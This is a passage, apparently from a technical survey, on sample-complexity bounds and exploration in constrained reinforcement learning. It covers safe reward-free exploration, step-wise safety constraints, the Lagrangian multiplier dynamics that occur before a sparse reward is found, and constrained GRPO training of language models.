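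The m³ factor may be a weakness of the proof. It arises because the proof has to cover every combination of multipliers on a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. Buckley and colleagues suspect that m³ is too high, since an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues had a strict bound proportional to m. That bound depends more heavily on the horizon, with (1 − γ)⁶ in the denominator instead of (1 − γ)⁵. At γ = 0.99, the older bound is better with more than ten constraints.

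Some systems run indefinitely, and what matters is their average reward and cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies this case with a simulator. Its formulas replace the horizon with two quantities that describe how slowly the system settles down. The transient time B bounds how long the agent takes, on average, to reach the states it will keep revisiting. The bias span, written W here, bounds how much more total reward or cost the agent can collect by starting in one state instead of another. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SA(B + W)/ε² samples, and strict feasibility takes 1/ζ² times as many.

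Wei and colleagues proved that even an algorithm that chooses its queries based on earlier answers cannot avoid the factor 1/ζ². Their upper bounds assume a condition on how much returns vary, and their lower bound that matches the full strict formula covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Factor for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | 1/(ζ(1 − γ))² |
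| Episodes of H steps, no simulator (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes | (H/ζ)² |
| m constraints, simulator (Buckley and colleagues) | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | (m/(ζ(1 − γ)))² |
| Average per step, simulator (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ζ²ε²) | 1/ζ² |

With a single constraint, the factor in every setting is the square of the ratio of the largest possible cost to ζ.

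The guarantee in the average-reward result is also weaker than the word "strict" suggests. The algorithm outputs a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one at the start and follows it forever. If a fleet of robots drew their policies this way, the fleet would meet the constraint on average, but some of the robots would violate it permanently, including half of them in the example of the two slot machines.

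### The missing effect of sparse rewards

None of these formulas depends on how sparse the reward is. They hold for the worst possible reward function, so they cover sparse ones. The theorems for a single constraint also assume that the learner knows the reward function. Vaswani and colleagues justify this by arguing that rewards are easier to learn than transition probabilities, which is true when the learner can query any state in a simulator. In the corridor, a learner with a simulator could query each of the 30 combinations of state and action once and then work out the route to the reward.

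Without a simulator, knowing the reward function is much less help. An agent may know that the reward follows the tenth advance and still have no idea which actions advance. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues copes because its bonuses direct it towards untried actions, so it avoids the exponential cost of random search. But their formula is a poor guide to how long a particular task will take. For the corridor, with ε = 0.1, it gives about three million episodes even in the relaxed case. Directed search needs at most 21. (An agent that must explore before it knows the reward function faces a different problem, reward-free exploration, which has bounds of its own.)

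Sparse rewards do not change how many extra samples a strict constraint requires, either. In the hardest problems that Vaswani and colleagues constructed, the agent earns a reward at every step in the work area, so the difficulty does not come from finding a rare reward. The mixing argument gives the same result whether the reward arrives once at the end of a task or steadily throughout. In both cases, giving up 1% of the possible reward lets the learner tighten the constraint by 1% of ζ, and it must estimate costs to that accuracy.

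### Violations during learning

The 2022 theorems constrain only the final policy, so a simulated crash during training adds to the sample count but does not violate the constraint. The corridor's budget, however, applied to every training episode. An agent that learns on a real machine and must also end with a strictly safe policy could face both kinds of delay.

Liu and colleagues do consider harm during learning, and they motivate their work with collisions and damaged equipment. Their theorems bound the total

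[ (C(π₁) − d) + (C(π₂) − d) + … + (C(π_K) − d) ]₊,

where πₖ is the policy in episode k and the plus sign means that a negative total counts as zero. Episodes under budget therefore cancel episodes over budget. With d = 25, a run of 1,000 episodes at an expected cost of 250, followed by 9,000 at zero, has a total violation of exactly zero.

The strict guarantee also concerns an average. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies it used in training, so the expected cost of the returned policy is the average expected cost of the training episodes. If the returned policy meets the budget, the training episodes also met it on average. This guarantee would suit a cost such as energy use or wear, but it is much too weak for injuries. The algorithm is also likely to do the most harm early in training, because it assumes unfamiliar actions have lower costs than its data suggest.

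Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish soft violation from hard violation in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. *Soft violation* is the net total described above. *Hard violation* adds up only the episodes that go over budget, so the run in the example would score 225,000 instead of zero. An agent with no soft violation can still accumulate hard violation at a constant rate for as long as it trains.

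Their paper, from October 2026, deals with continuous states, where counting states is useless. It assumes that a short list of numerical features determines the transition probabilities, and the agent must learn these features from data. To learn them, the agent sometimes takes random actions, so the policy it executes differs from the policy it would return. Zhou and colleagues give bounds for each. Over K rounds of training, the hard violation of the return policies grows no faster than √K, while that of the executed policies may grow as fast as K^(7/8). If we ignore constants and scale cost to lie between 0 and 1, the bounds bring the average violation below 1% after 10⁴ rounds for the return policies and 10¹⁶ for the executed ones. These are upper limits, and a better algorithm or a better proof may reduce them. The bounds also make learning look easier than it is, because they don't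 count all the steps the agent takes to reach the states it samples.

Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not make each episode safe during learning. In their comparison of earlier algorithms, every algorithm with a hard violation of zero starts out knowing some safe actions, as the agent in the corridor did.

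## Exploring without a reward signal under a cost budget

Until an agent first finds a sparse reward, it has to explore without guidance. Theorists study this problem as *reward-free exploration*, in which the agent explores without any reward and must learn its environment well enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given afterwards. This is harder than finding one particular reward, because the agent must prepare for every possible reward function. An agent that can do it can also find a sparse reward, though perhaps not in the quickest way.

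Suppose rewards and costs are scaled so that neither can total more than 1 in an episode. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, good reward-free algorithms explore for on the order of HS²A/ε² episodes. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs HSA/ε² under a relaxed constraint when it is given the reward function. Exploring without the reward function therefore takes about S times as many episodes.

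In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) showed that an agent can explore without a reward signal first and work out a policy that meets its constraints later. Their method does not limit the harm the agent does while exploring. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) added that limit and reported that it requires almost no extra samples, in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*.

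### How SWEET explores

SWEET needs a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is at most d − κ, where d is the budget and κ is the baseline's margin. The agent knows the cost of every state and action but not the transition probabilities. This assumption would suit a robot that knows collisions are harmful but not which movements cause them.

The agent builds a model of the environment from its data and computes an uncertainty U(π) for each policy π. U(π) is an upper bound on the model's error in estimating the policy's expected total reward or cost, for any reward and cost functions. Exploration in the version for finite environments works as follows.

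1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode, starting with the baseline, and updates the model.
2. It adds the baseline's uncertainty to the baseline's estimated cost. If the sum is d − κ/2 or more, the model is still too crude to judge other policies, and the agent runs the baseline again.
3. Otherwise it forms a safe set, which contains every policy whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is at most d.
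4. It picks the most uncertain policy in the safe set and returns to step 1. It stops when even that policy's uncertainty is below a threshold T.

With high probability, a policy's true cost is at most its estimated cost plus its uncertainty, so every policy in the safe set meets the budget. With a budget of d = 0.2, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.07 qualifies, but one with the same estimated cost and an uncertainty of 0.10 does not. As data accumulate, uncertainties shrink and more policies qualify.

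The agent is thus pessimistic about cost but seeks out whatever it knows least about. Its uncertainty measure works like an intrinsic reward. Each action in each state has a bonus that shrinks in proportion to the number of times the agent has tried it, and a policy's uncertainty depends on the bonuses the agent can expect to collect by following it.

When exploration ends, the agent receives a reward function and possibly a new constraint. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost plus uncertainty fits the new budget.

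### What cautious policies reveal about bold ones

One objection to this method is that the agent stops when it is certain enough about the policies in its safe set, but the best policy for the reward may lie outside that set, where the agent has never been allowed to go. Huang and colleagues answer this objection by considering mixtures of policies.

Suppose the agent chooses a policy at random at the start of each episode, running a bold policy with probability w and the baseline otherwise. The mixture's estimated cost is linear in w, while its uncertainty is *concave*, meaning that the curve never falls below the straight line between its endpoints. A mixture that uses the bold policy in 5% of episodes therefore has at least 5% of the bold policy's uncertainty.

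Suppose the budget is 0.2, the baseline has an estimated cost of 0.10 with almost no uncertainty, and a bold policy has an estimated cost of 0.90. A mixture that puts 5% weight on the bold policy and the rest on the baseline has an estimated cost of 0.14. If this mixture is in the safe set when the agent stops exploring with T = 0.001, its uncertainty is at most 0.001, so the bold policy's uncertainty is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The agent has therefore learned enough about the bold policy without ever running it on its own.

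The mixture must be in the safe set. If it were outside, its uncertainty would be above 0.06, and as w rose from zero, the sum of estimated cost and uncertainty would reach 0.2 at some weight below 5%. The mixture at that weight would be in the safe set and have an estimated cost below 0.14, so its uncertainty would be above 0.06. The agent would then still be exploring, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped.

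In general, this argument limits the uncertainty of every policy to 4T/κ. Huang and colleagues then repeat it with the safest possible policy in place of the baseline. The agent doesn't need to know which policy is safest, because the first round has already shown that this policy's uncertainty is low. After many repetitions, the limit improves to roughly 2T/ζ or a small multiple of it, where the Slater constant ζ is the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy. (They call this gap the safety margin and write it Δ.) The baseline cannot be safer than the safest policy, so ζ is at least as large as κ.

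The proof requires a concave measure of uncertainty, which Huang and colleagues had to design. Similar algorithms usually cap the estimated value of each action at 1, the highest possible total. SWEET instead caps the average value of each state, which preserves concavity.

### How many extra samples

To bring the uncertainty of every policy down to about ε, the agent must continue until T is about εζ. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so this takes on the order of

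(HS²A / ζ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes when only exploration is subject to a constraint. The term in κ comes from the baseline's margin, and at most doubles the total unless κ is smaller than ε. Without a constraint the figure would be HS²A/ε², so the bound for safe exploration is larger by a factor of about 1/ζ². If the final policy must also meet a constraint, and exceed it by nothing, the bound gains a second factor of the same kind. The table takes ζ to be the same for both constraints and ε to be much smaller than κ.

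| ζ, as a share of the largest possible cost | Only exploration constrained | Exploration and final policy constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same as without a constraint | the same as without a constraint |
| 0.1 | 100 times as many episodes | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.01 | 10,000 times as many | 100 million times as many |

The title is therefore right only in a limited sense. The safety constraint doesn't change how the number of episodes needed grows with the number of states or actions, the episode length or the required accuracy. Huang and colleagues treat the constraint's remaining effect as a constant factor, but that factor is very large when the budget is tight.

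These are upper bounds, however, and the factor for exploration looks too pessimistic. In the finite version, the uncertainty is the square root of a concave quantity, so a mixture that runs the bold policy in 1% of episodes has at least 10% of the bold policy's uncertainty. The general proof uses a lower bound of only 1%. With the stronger bound, the same argument gives a factor of about 1/ζ when ε is small, so a ζ of 0.1 would mean ten times as many episodes instead of a hundred. One would expect this factor, because if the budget lets the agent run a bold policy in only a tenth of its episodes, collecting the same data takes ten times as long. Similarly, a budget of 0.01 slowed the ten-step corridor about a hundredfold.

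The second factor in the table is harder to avoid. It comes from requiring strict feasibility, and the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues shows that on the hardest problems it applies even to an agent that knows the reward.

Huang and colleagues also extended SWEET to *low-rank* environments, which may have a huge number of states but whose transition probabilities depend on a short list of features that the agent must learn. With p features, the leading term is on the order of

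H³p⁴A² / (κ²ζ²ε²)

when ε is small and only exploration is constrained. The number of states has gone, but there is a new factor of 1/κ². To learn the features, the agent has to take some actions at random, and a random action may be costly. The algorithm therefore takes them at only two steps of an episode, with probability κ/6 at each, which can add no more than κ/3 to the expected cost. With κ and ζ both at 0.1, the bound is 10,000 times the figure for unconstrained exploration.

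The unconstrained version of this bound improved on all earlier exploration results for such environments, but it does not show how many more samples safety requires. The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with a finite list of candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and can always find the one that best fits its data. These assumptions are not guaranteed to hold for a neural network trained on camera images.

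### Learning without a baseline

Like the agent in the corridor, SWEET needs some prior knowledge to stay within budget from the first episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can avoid violations altogether, with high probability, if it knows a baseline policy that is strictly within budget. If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the agent can still keep its total violation below a fixed limit, however long it trains. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends safe exploration beyond finite tables but still assumes a known, strictly safe policy.

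In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) extract the baseline from records of an existing system whose policy was safe but unknown, so an engineer need not supply one. They prove that this works nearly as well as knowing the policy if the records are extensive enough.

Their algorithm, StepMix, blends the baseline with an optimistic policy, and its price for safety is strikingly low. Li and colleagues measure *regret*, the total reward the agent gives up during learning compared with the best policy. Over K episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step, it is on the order of

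√(H³SAK) + H³SAg/κ²,

where g is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. The first term is the same as without a constraint, and the second does not grow with K. In earlier algorithms for general cost constraints, 1/κ multiplied the growing term.

StepMix handles only the constraint that the expected *reward* of each episode must not fall more than κ below the baseline's. If the baseline never reaches a sparse reward, it receives no reward, and the constraint would permit any policy. The result is therefore useful for improving a system that already works, but is little help in finding a first reward without causing harm.

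### When no step may be unsafe

SWEET's safety guarantee limits only expected cost, so it permits occasional accidents. If each accident has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, the agent could have 10,000 accidents in a million episodes and still meet the theorem's guarantee of zero constraint violation.

The mixing argument works only with this tolerance. Mixing a dangerous policy with a safe baseline lowers the average danger, but the mixture can still cause the same accident. If no step may ever be unsafe, the agent may not mix in a policy at any weight above zero unless that policy is already safe by itself. The permitted mixtures then contain only policies the agent could have run alone, so low uncertainty about these mixtures does not imply low uncertainty about other policies.

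The argument still works for a limit on the probability of an accident, because that probability is also linear in the mixing weight, but it fails if the limit is exactly zero. A designer who accepts one accident in a thousand flights could therefore still use the argument.

#### Counting violations at every step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop both the baseline and the averaging. A state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold. The agent doesn't know which states are unsafe, and it observes a state's cost with random noise on each visit. Its violation is the sum of all the excesses over the threshold, so safe steps don't offset unsafe ones.

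Avoiding unsafe states requires looking ahead, because a state can be harmless in itself but make an unsafe one unavoidable, as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop. The SRF-UCRL algorithm records which states have followed each action. It works backwards from the end of the episode, marking a state as potentially unsafe if every action there might lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. It then explores the most uncertain actions among those that appear to avoid marked states.

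Unlike SWEET, it treats states as safe until the data suggest otherwise. This optimism keeps the number of samples low. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the constraint adds a term that grows only as 1/ε to a total that grows as 1/ε². The extra term is about Sε/H² of the original one, or 1% for S = 100 states, H = 100 steps and ε = 1. The formula does not include a safety margin. "Nearly no additional sample complexity" would be a fairer description of this result than of SWEET's, but only because the agent violates the constraint while gathering information.

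Over T steps of exploration (T here counts steps, and is not SWEET's threshold), the total violation is at most on the order of

√(ST) + S²AH².

The square root comes from states that are only slightly over the threshold. After n visits, the agent's estimate of a state's cost is still wrong by about 1/√n, so the agent may keep returning to a state that exceeds the threshold by less than that. A hundred times as many steps lead to ten times as much total violation, so the average per step falls. For a related algorithm that does receive rewards, Xiong and colleagues proved that total violation stops growing if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount. That condition would usually hold for crashes but might not for a motor running slightly too hot.

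The other term accounts for new transitions, in which an action leads to a state that has never followed it before. Each new transition can spoil the rest of the episode, which is up to H steps, and there can be at most S²AH of them. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and H = 100 steps per episode, the term is 400 million. The bound is therefore uninformative until the agent has taken at least that many steps, although far fewer new transitions would occur in an environment where each action has few possible outcomes.

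Xiong and colleagues proved that any algorithm with low regret on every problem must have a violation of order √(ST) on some problem, so a better algorithm cannot avoid the square root in general. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, reached a similar result for environments with infinitely many states. Their violation grows as the square root of the number of episodes, and their lower bound grows at the same rate. They recommend trying suspicious actions early, because an agent with no known safe action has to find out which ones are harmful, and learning this early makes all later episodes safer. That is sensible if violations are small and repairable, but it could be disastrous if a single violation can destroy the machine.

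#### Avoiding violations at every step

Some algorithms keep every step safe with high probability, but they need much more prior knowledge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a safe action in every state, that cost is a linear function of known features, and that the available actions are *star-convex*. This means that for any available action, the agent can also take every action between it and the safe one.

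These assumptions allow another form of mixing. The agent takes an action a tenth of the way from the safe action to the bold one, instead of running a bold policy in a tenth of its episodes. Since cost is linear, the change in cost is also a tenth of the full change, so the agent can measure it safely and multiply by ten to estimate the full change. Multiplying also enlarges the measurement error tenfold, so a single step of this size needs about a hundred times as many measurements as trying the bold action directly for the same accuracy.

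Amani and colleagues assume that only actions can be unsafe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) also allows for unsafe states. Its agent starts with a known set of safe transitions and expands it, accepting an action only if every state that might follow is safe at that step and leaves a safe way to continue. To check this, the agent must know in advance which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. The proof also requires star-convexity and assumes that small changes in an action cause only small changes in reward and later transitions.

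Shi and colleagues proved a regret bound that is inversely proportional to a safety margin, so cutting the margin to a tenth makes the bound ten times larger. They also proved that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable, but the margin-dependent loss in their lower bound does not grow with the number of episodes. It is therefore still unknown how much a small margin must slow learning in the long run. Their agent also knows the reward function, so the result does not cover reward-free exploration.

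Star-convexity often fails in practice. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, in which a car reaches an intersection as another approaches. It can go slowly and let the other car pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but an intermediate speed would cause a collision. They also found an error in the regret proof of Amani and colleagues. The proof used a theorem for a fixed set of actions, but the agent's safe set changes as it collects data. They repaired the proof for the star-convex case.

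For cases like the intersection, Roknilamouki and colleagues propose an algorithm that first takes random actions very close to the known safe one. The data from this phase stabilise its estimate of which actions are safe, including distant ones, before it pursues reward. The agent can thus learn that accelerating is safe without passing through the speeds in between. The algorithm still requires a known safe action in every state that the agent can vary slightly, and a cost that is linear in the features.

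Xiong and colleagues point out that a finite table of unrelated actions cannot be star-convex, because there is nothing between one entry and the next. The cost of one action also gives no information about the cost of another. An agent that knows a safe baseline here, and may never take an unsafe step, can only repeat what it already knows to be safe.

SWEET's optimistic result therefore depends on the constraint applying to average cost. Without a baseline, an agent can still learn at nearly the usual rate if its designers accept some violations, and the low-rank version shows that the method can work without a finite table. But if the limit applies to every step and allows no exceptions, even a known baseline and a small table are not enough. The agent then needs a way to infer the risk of an action it has never taken, for example from the similarity between neighbouring states in a continuous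 environment.

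## What Lagrangian training does before the first reward

SWEET and similar algorithms send the agent towards whatever it knows least about, so they make progress without a reward. Most deep-learning methods for safe reinforcement learning don't direct exploration this way. They combine a learner that estimates future reward, one that estimates future cost and a rule for balancing the two. Until the agent finds a reward, the reward estimates carry no information, so the agent can only learn to avoid cost, and the easiest way to do that is often to do nothing.

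### The multiplier as a price

The most common balancing rule is the *Lagrangian method*. It looks for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where R and C are the expected reward and cost per episode and d is the budget. While λ is fixed, the agent just maximises reward minus λ times cost, which any ordinary algorithm can do. After each batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the multiplier:

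λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

Here C is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) applies the same rule after every episode. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small code changes turn PPO into a constrained method, PPO-Lagrangian, but λ and the policy can oscillate.

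Girstl and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, the method converges to the best policy that stays within budget. That guarantee does not bound how long the agent takes to find its first reward.

### The gradient before the first reward

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method. In its simplest form, such a method runs the current policy for N episodes and then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

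g = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − λCᵢ − b) ∇log π(episode i),

where Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the reward and cost of episode i, and b is the batch average of Rᵢ − λCᵢ. The last factor is the direction that makes the actions of episode i more likely. Episodes that scored above average therefore become more likely, and the rest less likely.

If every Rᵢ is zero, the formula reduces to

g = −(λ/N) Σ (Cᵢ − C̄) ∇log π(episode i),

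where C̄ is the average cost. The direction depends only on cost, and λ sets the size of the step. Practical algorithms use learned estimates for each action instead of whole-episode totals, but reward estimates that have only ever seen zeros soon settle at zero, so the result is the same.

Training before the first reward depends on how much cost untrained behaviour incurs. If the cost is within budget, λ stays at zero, the gradient is zero, and the agent keeps acting at random, as it would without a constraint. If the cost is over budget, λ rises and the agent learns to avoid cost, which a robot among obstacles can do by standing still. λ then falls back towards zero, but the robot stays still because the gradient is also zero when λ = 0. Many implementations add a small bonus for random behaviour, which would slowly return the robot to random search but do nothing more.

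In the ten-step corridor, an agent that chooses among its three actions at random hits a hazard in half of its episodes. This is far above the budget of 0.01, so λ rises quickly. In the first state, the harmless action leads to no hits, the hazard to one, and advancing to about 0.5 on average, because the agent still acts at random in the later states. The cost term therefore penalises advancing more than the harmless action, which ends the episode. The agent could also avoid hits by learning which action advances in each state, but it rarely visits the later states and will probably stop advancing before it learns what to do there.

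### CRPO and CPO

Two other well-known methods do not use a Lagrange multiplier that builds up over time. CRPO (2021) updates the policy to increase reward when the estimated cost is within budget and to reduce cost when it is not. CPO (constrained policy optimisation, 2017) limits how far each update may change the policy and seeks the highest reward within that limit and the budget. If no policy within that limit meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

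When every sampled reward is zero, CRPO's reward step has no direction, and all the policies CPO can move to appear to earn the same reward. Both methods reduce cost until the agent is within budget, then stop reducing it. This leaves slightly more room for exploration than the Lagrangian method does, although the search is still random. With a budget of 5, the agent can keep moving at a cost of about 5, whereas a multiplier that has built up keeps pushing the cost towards zero.

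A budget of zero removes even this advantage. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent earns its reward by moving to a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy moves there and takes the safe action. But as long as the agent sometimes takes the dangerous one, staying in the first state also reduces cost, and CPO's updates never make the move more likely. An agent that starts with a 50% chance of moving can therefore never earn more than half the best reward. The example assumes exact knowledge of rewards and costs, so more data would not help.

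Each SB-TRPO update must achieve only a fraction of the greatest cost reduction available, which leaves the rest of the update free to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues proved that an idealised version converges to the best zero-cost policy in finite environments. Leaving room to improve reward corrects a fault in CPO, but it doesn't help while the reward gradient is zero.

In tests reported in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that CRPO kept crossing the cost limit and used only 35.6% of its steps to improve reward. Their algorithm, ESPO, improves reward and cost together when the agent is near the limit. It also collects larger batches of samples when the reward and cost gradients point more than 90° apart, and smaller batches otherwise.

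On three tasks, ESPO used between 5.1 and 6.2 million steps, on average about 29% fewer than the 8 million CRPO used. On two others, it used 7.3 and 7.6 million, on average about 25% fewer than the 10 million used by PPO-Lagrangian and two more methods. ESPO also earned more reward. The step counts cover whole training runs, so they don't show how many steps each method needed to reach a given score.

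All five tasks involve reaching, walking, standing up or hopping, and their standard rewards measure progress at every step. With a sparse reward, ESPO would probably collect the smaller batch when the agent most needs more episodes, because a reward gradient of zero cannot conflict with the safety gradient.

### How slowly the price falls

A high multiplier can block a good policy for a long time. Suppose the budget is 5, η is 0.05, and a robot that moves at random incurs a cost of 25 per episode. The multiplier rises by 0.05 × (25 − 5) = 1 per update and reaches 10 after ten updates. By then the robot has learned to stand still, which incurs a cost of 0.

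Suppose a route to the target has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, well within budget. At λ = 10 the route scores 1 − 10 × 2 = −19, while standing still scores 0. If the robot happens to reach the target for the first time by this route, the next update makes it less likely to do so again.

The route scores better than standing still only when λ is below 0.5. While the robot idles, each update lowers λ by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so λ takes 38 updates to fall to 0.5. At 20,000 steps per update, this is 760,000 steps, or about 21 hours for a robot that acts ten times a second. The robot must then find the route again.

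The multiplier λ took ten updates to rise but takes 38 to fall, because cost can exceed the budget d by a large amount but can never be less than zero. λ therefore falls by at most ηd per update. If the budget were 2.5 and λ again started at 10, the fall would take twice as long, 76 updates. With a budget of zero, λ would never fall. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit in Safety Gym from 25 to 0 and found that Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training, and a multiplier that can only rise may well have contributed.

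A larger step size would hardly help. With η = 0.5, λ would reach 100 in the same ten updates and then take 40 more to fall to 0.5. Making the reward ten times larger would help more, since the route would then beat standing still once λ fell below 5, which takes 20 updates. But the designer would have to guess the cost of a route that nobody has found in order to choose the right scale.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained the delay in terms of control engineering. The standard update is a form of *integral control*, so λ is a running total of past excesses and tends to overshoot. They added one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. In the example, if the first of these terms equalled the current excess, it would lower λ by 5 as soon as the cost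 fell to zero, and the wait would drop from 38 updates to 18.

Researchers are still working on this delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the oscillation to a multiplier that lags behind rapid changes in the policy's safety, and adds immediate feedback to compensate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances, and treats both the standard update and Stooke's version as special cases.

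Even if the multiplier λ falls at once, the agent's behaviour may take longer to change. Some agents learn the value of reward minus λ times cost as a single number. Girstl and colleagues point out that such an agent must slowly relearn its values whenever λ changes a lot. The idle robot might still rate the route at −19 after λ has fallen to zero. Girstl and colleagues' own algorithm learns reward and cost separately and applies λ only when it chooses an action, so a change in λ takes effect immediately.

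### Language models with all-or-nothing rewards

Language models often learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A popular algorithm for this, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to the same question. It rates each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that this division can interfere with the multiplier. Their analysis is general, but the effect is easiest to see before the first reward. If the algorithm combines reward and cost first and then divides, every zero-reward episode gets the rating

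(−λCᵢ + λC̄) / (λσ) = −(Cᵢ − C̄) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of cost in the group. The multiplier cancels, so a price of 0.001 pushes the agent away from cost as hard as a price of 10. If the algorithm instead divides reward and cost by their own standard deviations before combining them, the rating is −λ(Cᵢ − C̄)/σ, and a low price has a weak effect.

They tested both versions in a 10 × 10 grid with lava on 20% of the squares, a battery that runs down and a reward only at the goal. The limits allowed a violation rate of 1% for lava and 1% for low battery. Over 512,000 episodes and five random seeds, the version that combines first pushed both violation rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. With the version that divides first, the rates rose towards their limits, so the agent used its violation budget, and training was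 more stable. The grid is small, with random starts and goals, so an untrained agent will sometimes find the goal by luck. If the goal were harder to find, the cancellation would probably do more harm, because the phase with no rewards would last longer.

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed something very like idling in a language model. They trained models to solve mathematics problems within a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When every token added to the cost, even in answers already within budget, the answers soon became extremely short and degenerate, and the reward dropped sharply. Their algorithm also combines reward and cost before dividing, so the cancellation may have played a part.

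LACONIC's policy updates penalize only the tokens beyond the budget. It also caps λ low enough that a correct answer of the maximum length still scores higher than a wrong answer within budget. One model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%, while its average answer shrank from 5,176 tokens to 2,462.

The first change would remove the robot's 38-update wait, because a route with a cost of 2 would incur no penalty under a budget of 5. A ceiling on the multiplier is better suited to limiting long-winded answers than to preventing physical harm, because a capped multiplier may be too low to enforce the limit when breaking it earns enough reward.

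### When the constraint makes the reward sparser

A stricter design gives the agent a reward only if the episode also stays within budget. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla analysed this design in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), using a binary tree in which the agent chooses left or right H times. Every endpoint has a reward, but only the leftmost is within budget. An agent that chooses at random needs 2ᴴ attempts on average to earn its first reward, or 4,096 when H is 12. They proved that a *curriculum*, which starts with a loose budget and tightens it as the agent improves, needs only on the order of H³ attempts.

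They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. They rewarded only correct answers that stayed within a strict length limit.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75–77% | 0% |
| No length limit | 90–91% | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 61–62% | 61–62% |
| Curriculum | 72–74% | 72–74% |

The curriculum removes the sparsity that the constraint adds, but not the sparsity of the task itself. It worked here because the model could already solve most of the problems. If the agent never succeeds under any budget, the method selects the loosest one, and the agent again searches without a constraint. The curriculum also lets the agent exceed the final budget during training, which is harmless when the budget limits tokens but may be unacceptable when it limits collisions.

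Girgis and colleagues saw a similar effect on a driving benchmark, where certain violations, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area, reduce a scene's score to zero. Training a model directly on this score lowered its result on real scenes from 0.65 to 0.61. Treating the violations as separate costs, each with its own multiplier, raised it to 0.77. A separate cost signal can therefore help the agent when the reward is zero, if avoiding harm is a large part of the task.

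In other problems, the sparse reward comes from meeting the safety requirement itself. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied *joint chance constraints*, which require the agent to stay safe for the whole episode with at least a given probability. A simulated vehicle had 15 steps to reach a target among forbidden zones, had to succeed at least 60% of the time, and had to use as little propulsion as possible. It earned a reward of λ at the end if it had arrived safely, and no reward otherwise. Here λ rewards success instead of penalizing harm, so standing still counts as failure.

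Ordinary training can be slow or unstable with such a reward, so Schmid and colleagues trained the agent in three stages. The agent first learned with a large λ from random starting points, some of which were presumably close to the target. It then practised from the true starting point. Finally, the program adjusted λ until the success rate was about right, estimating that rate from 1,000 trial runs after every episode.

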